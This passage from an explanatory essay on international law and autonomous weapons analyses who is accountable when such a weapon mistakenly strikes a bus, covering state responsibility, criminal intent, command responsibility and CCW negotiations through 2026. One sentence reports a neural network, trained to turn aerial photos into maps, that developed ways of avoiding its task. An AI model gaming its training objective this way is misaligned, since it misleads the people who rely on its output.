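Governments disagree about responsibility for accidents. The United States told the CCW's expert group in 2021 that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even if a malfunction or unexpected behaviour causes them. Under the US view, the state in the one-in-1,000 version would probably owe nothing. The Swiss view is more demanding, though a state could still dispute whether an unforeseeable strike on a bus was unlawful.

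If the weapon makes one mistake in 10, the decision to use it in this place is open to question. States have not agreed on an error rate that makes a weapon indiscriminate. Bo and colleagues discuss a system that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time, and think such questions should be answered case by case. A weapon that errs one time in 10 might be lawful over a closed military zone but unlawful beside a bus route. Reconnaissance therefore matters as much as the trials, and a state that relied on one photograph from the previous day would find its decision hard to defend.

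In the sabotage version, the strike is still attributable to the state through the commander. But if the breach requires intent, it matters who employed the programmer. The conduct of a soldier or official is attributable to the state even when they disobey instructions. A private contractor's conduct is attributable only if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The state could also be responsible for failing to review the weapon properly before using it.

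Geiss thought the hardest cases were those like the one-in-1,000 version, in which a commander fields a thoroughly tested weapon without negligence and it still violates the law. He suggested two remedies. States could accept liability without proof of fault, as they have for activities in outer space, or they could spell out the precautions they owe before deployment, such as automatic shut-off and real-time monitoring, with stricter duties in a city than in an empty area. He reasoned that a state that gains from an unpredictable technology should bear its risks. Either remedy could help the passengers' families only indirectly, because the general rules leave it to states to invoke another state's responsibility.

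### Individual criminal responsibility

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges took that awareness to require "virtual certainty".

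The commander in the one-in-1,000 version is nowhere near this standard. Even in the one-in-10 version, a single stray bus has only a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken for a target. Traffic changes the calculation. If the commander expects 30 civilian vehicles to pass and the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. For the better weapon it is about 3 per cent. (Real software errors may not be independent, since a type of bus that confuses the system once may confuse it every time.)

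McDougall thinks a prosecutor would have a good chance of convicting someone who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into an area full of civilians, at least of wilful killing or murder. The crime of attacking civilians would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that the commander intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, falls between virtual certainty and an honest mistake. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, uses the word "wilfully" in defining its war crimes of unlawful attack. The ICRC's commentary and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both read that word as including recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute does not mention recklessness, and according to Bo and colleagues, many scholars conclude that the article generally excludes it. Lawyers also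 dispute whether the statute's war crimes cover *dolus eventualis*, a related civil-law concept in which a person foresees a likely result and accepts it.

A commander who sends the one-in-10 weapon over a road with a few buses might therefore be guilty in a national court that applies the protocol's standard, but not at the International Criminal Court. Some states punish negligence through their own criminal law or military discipline, but it is not enough for a conviction under either treaty, so an officer who carelessly left the trial report unread may be safer from prosecution than one who read it and went ahead.

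The programmer who listed civilian vehicles is the clearest criminal in the example, but did not launch the weapon. McDougall suggests charging such a person with indirect perpetration, which means committing a crime through an innocent person, here the commander. If the commander was part of the plan, both could be co-perpetrators.

A charge of aiding and abetting would work less well because it depends on a crime by the main perpetrator, and an innocent commander has not committed one. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, whose work McDougall discusses, identified another obstacle: a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict, and programmers often finish their work before the conflict starts. This requirement is part of the definition of a war crime, so it could also hinder a prosecution for indirect perpetration.

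### Command responsibility

Command responsibility looks more promising against an officer who should have known better, because it does not require actual knowledge. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies to military commanders with effective control over the forces that commit the crimes, and the crimes must result from a failure to exercise that control properly.

But the weapon that hit the bus is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, because crimes require a guilty mind and the court can try only human beings. If the commander launched it personally and nobody else did wrong, Article 28 does not apply, no matter how badly the weapon performed in testing.

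Some lawyers want to extend the doctrine. Peter Margulies, for example, would apply it to the supervision of machines and require commanders to monitor them in real time and review their results often. McDougall doubts that this would help much. She argues that prosecutors can probably charge a commander who has really done wrong as a perpetrator, and that a commander who has not would not be convicted under the revised doctrine either. Her argument works better for deliberate wrongdoing than for neglect, because a negligent commander generally cannot be convicted as a perpetrator. An extended doctrine could therefore make some people liable who are not liable under present law.

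The existing doctrine does work when a human subordinate is guilty. Suppose the programmer is a soldier who works under the commander's authority during the war, and a colleague warns the commander about the target list. If the commander ignores the warning, both the programmer and the commander could be liable. The commander would be liable for failing to supervise the programmer, regardless of who launched the weapon.

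### Duties after the launch

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Bo and colleagues also list this rule as customary law, so it binds states outside the treaty. Suppose that in the fourth hour the commander's screen shows that the weapon has selected the bus, and the commander does nothing although there is time to call off the strike. The commander has then broken the law, even if the launch was lawful.

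The protocol defines an attack but doesn't specify when one begins or ends. If it begins at the launch, as Marauhn's argument seems to require, the duty to cancel lasts the full six hours, which makes it harder to claim that only the launch matters. If the attack begins when the weapon selects a target or fires, the duty to cancel may last only seconds, although the commander must still take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation.

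The state would be responsible for the commander's failure to act, but it is less certain that the commander would be convicted of a crime. Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, though a court could treat it as evidence of intent. Lawyers also disagree about whether a person can commit this kind of crime by omission, and the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule. The Katanga judgment gives a prosecutor some help, because the judges included in their description of intent for murder someone who "failed to act" while aware that death would occur in the ordinary course of events.

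The commander's responsibility depends heavily on what the commander sees. A commander who sees only that a bus has entered the area, and knows that the weapon misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000, has good reason to expect the weapon to ignore the bus. That reason disappears if the commander sees that the weapon has selected the bus. McDougall points out that an operator with a veto may have too little time to use it, or no independent information about the target. If nobody could recall the weapon, investigators would have to ask whether releasing it for six hours was a reasonable precaution.

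### Does a gap remain?

A year after the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made a detailed case for an accountability gap. Like Docherty's statement in Geneva, it accepts that courts could punish deliberate misuse, but it expects direct liability to be rare. That expectation is right for the one-in-1,000 version, and under the Rome Statute it is probably right for the one-in-10 version unless the commander expected a lot of civilian traffic.

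The argument depends partly on what one compares the strike with. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon's unlawful act "criminal" if the act would be a crime when done with intent. By that standard, the strike on the bus is like a murder that nobody committed. But it also resembles a careful soldier's honest mistake, which is not a war crime either. The second comparison seems closer in the one-in-1,000 version, since nobody wanted to kill civilians and the software misidentified the bus. That comparison doesn't answer the worry that such mistakes could become much more common. Human Rights Watch also rejects compensation without fault as a substitute for punishment, so Geiss's proposal would not satisfy it.

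McFarland gave the reply closest to Marauhn's. In a passage that McDougall quotes, McFarland argued that it is illegal to use a weapon in an attack if nobody can take sufficient precautions to ensure that it strikes only legal targets. If people do take those precautions, he continued, they exercise control over the weapon, which closes any accountability gap. The passage does not cite Marauhn, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced McFarland.

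This works well against a state that sends the one-in-10 weapon to a busy road, but less well against an individual, because an illegal launch is not necessarily a crime. McDougall's own objection is that a careful commander could lawfully deploy a weapon that later does something nobody predicted, because the law does not demand perfection and no testing can be exhaustive. As an example of unexpected behaviour, she cites a neural network that Stanford and Google researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but which developed ways of avoiding the task.

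McDougall seems right about this. McFarland can identify the people who controlled the weapon through their precautions, but if those precautions were good enough, these people have done nothing to be punished for. McDougall thinks states should first decide which weapons and uses are acceptable, and can then amend criminal law if they want to close the gap. She does not conclude that states must ban or restrict the weapons.

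The legal scholar Neha Jain proposed an amendment that would fit the launch argument particularly well. It would punish a commander who authorises a deployment if that person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care. This could cover the commander who never read that the weapon failed one time in 10 but, as McDougall notes, not the careful commander in the one-in-1,000 version. Some critics also fear that lower standards would create scapegoats.

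Bo and colleagues point out another weakness in focusing on one commander. Suppose the weapon's true error rate was one in 10, but careless testers reported one in 1,000. Commanders may normally assume that testers acted in good faith, so the serious failure was in the testing, months before the launch and somewhere else. The study describes two views of such cases. One is that the law requires a single person, such as the commander, to answer for the decision to use the weapon and all the legal judgments behind it. The other is that these duties can be shared along the chain of command. The second view is easier to apply in state responsibility than in criminal law, because a court cannot combine several people's small mistakes to make one person guilty.

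### What states have agreed

In 2019 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted non-binding guiding principles. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. It applies to the weapon's entire life cycle, so it covers the work of testers and programmers as well as the launch. Another calls for accountability under existing international law, including by operating weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". That phrase resembles Marauhn's language but is too common to show that he influenced the text. Neither principle identifies who would be liable for the bus.

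The group then worked on elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional, since nothing was final until states had agreed on everything. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), in March 2026 the draft's section on accountability kept both the principle about machines and the reference to a human chain of command and control. The campaign welcomed the principle but insisted that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

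The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability to the draft as foundations for human control and accountability. These would matter in the bus case, where investigators would need to find out what the commander could have expected and why the weapon fired. In another transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. On that reading, a careful launch could still be enough.

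By then more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final text as incomplete but sufficient to start negotiating a treaty, and urges the November review conference to do so.

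On 21 November the conference agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states wanted binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and reports that states left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.
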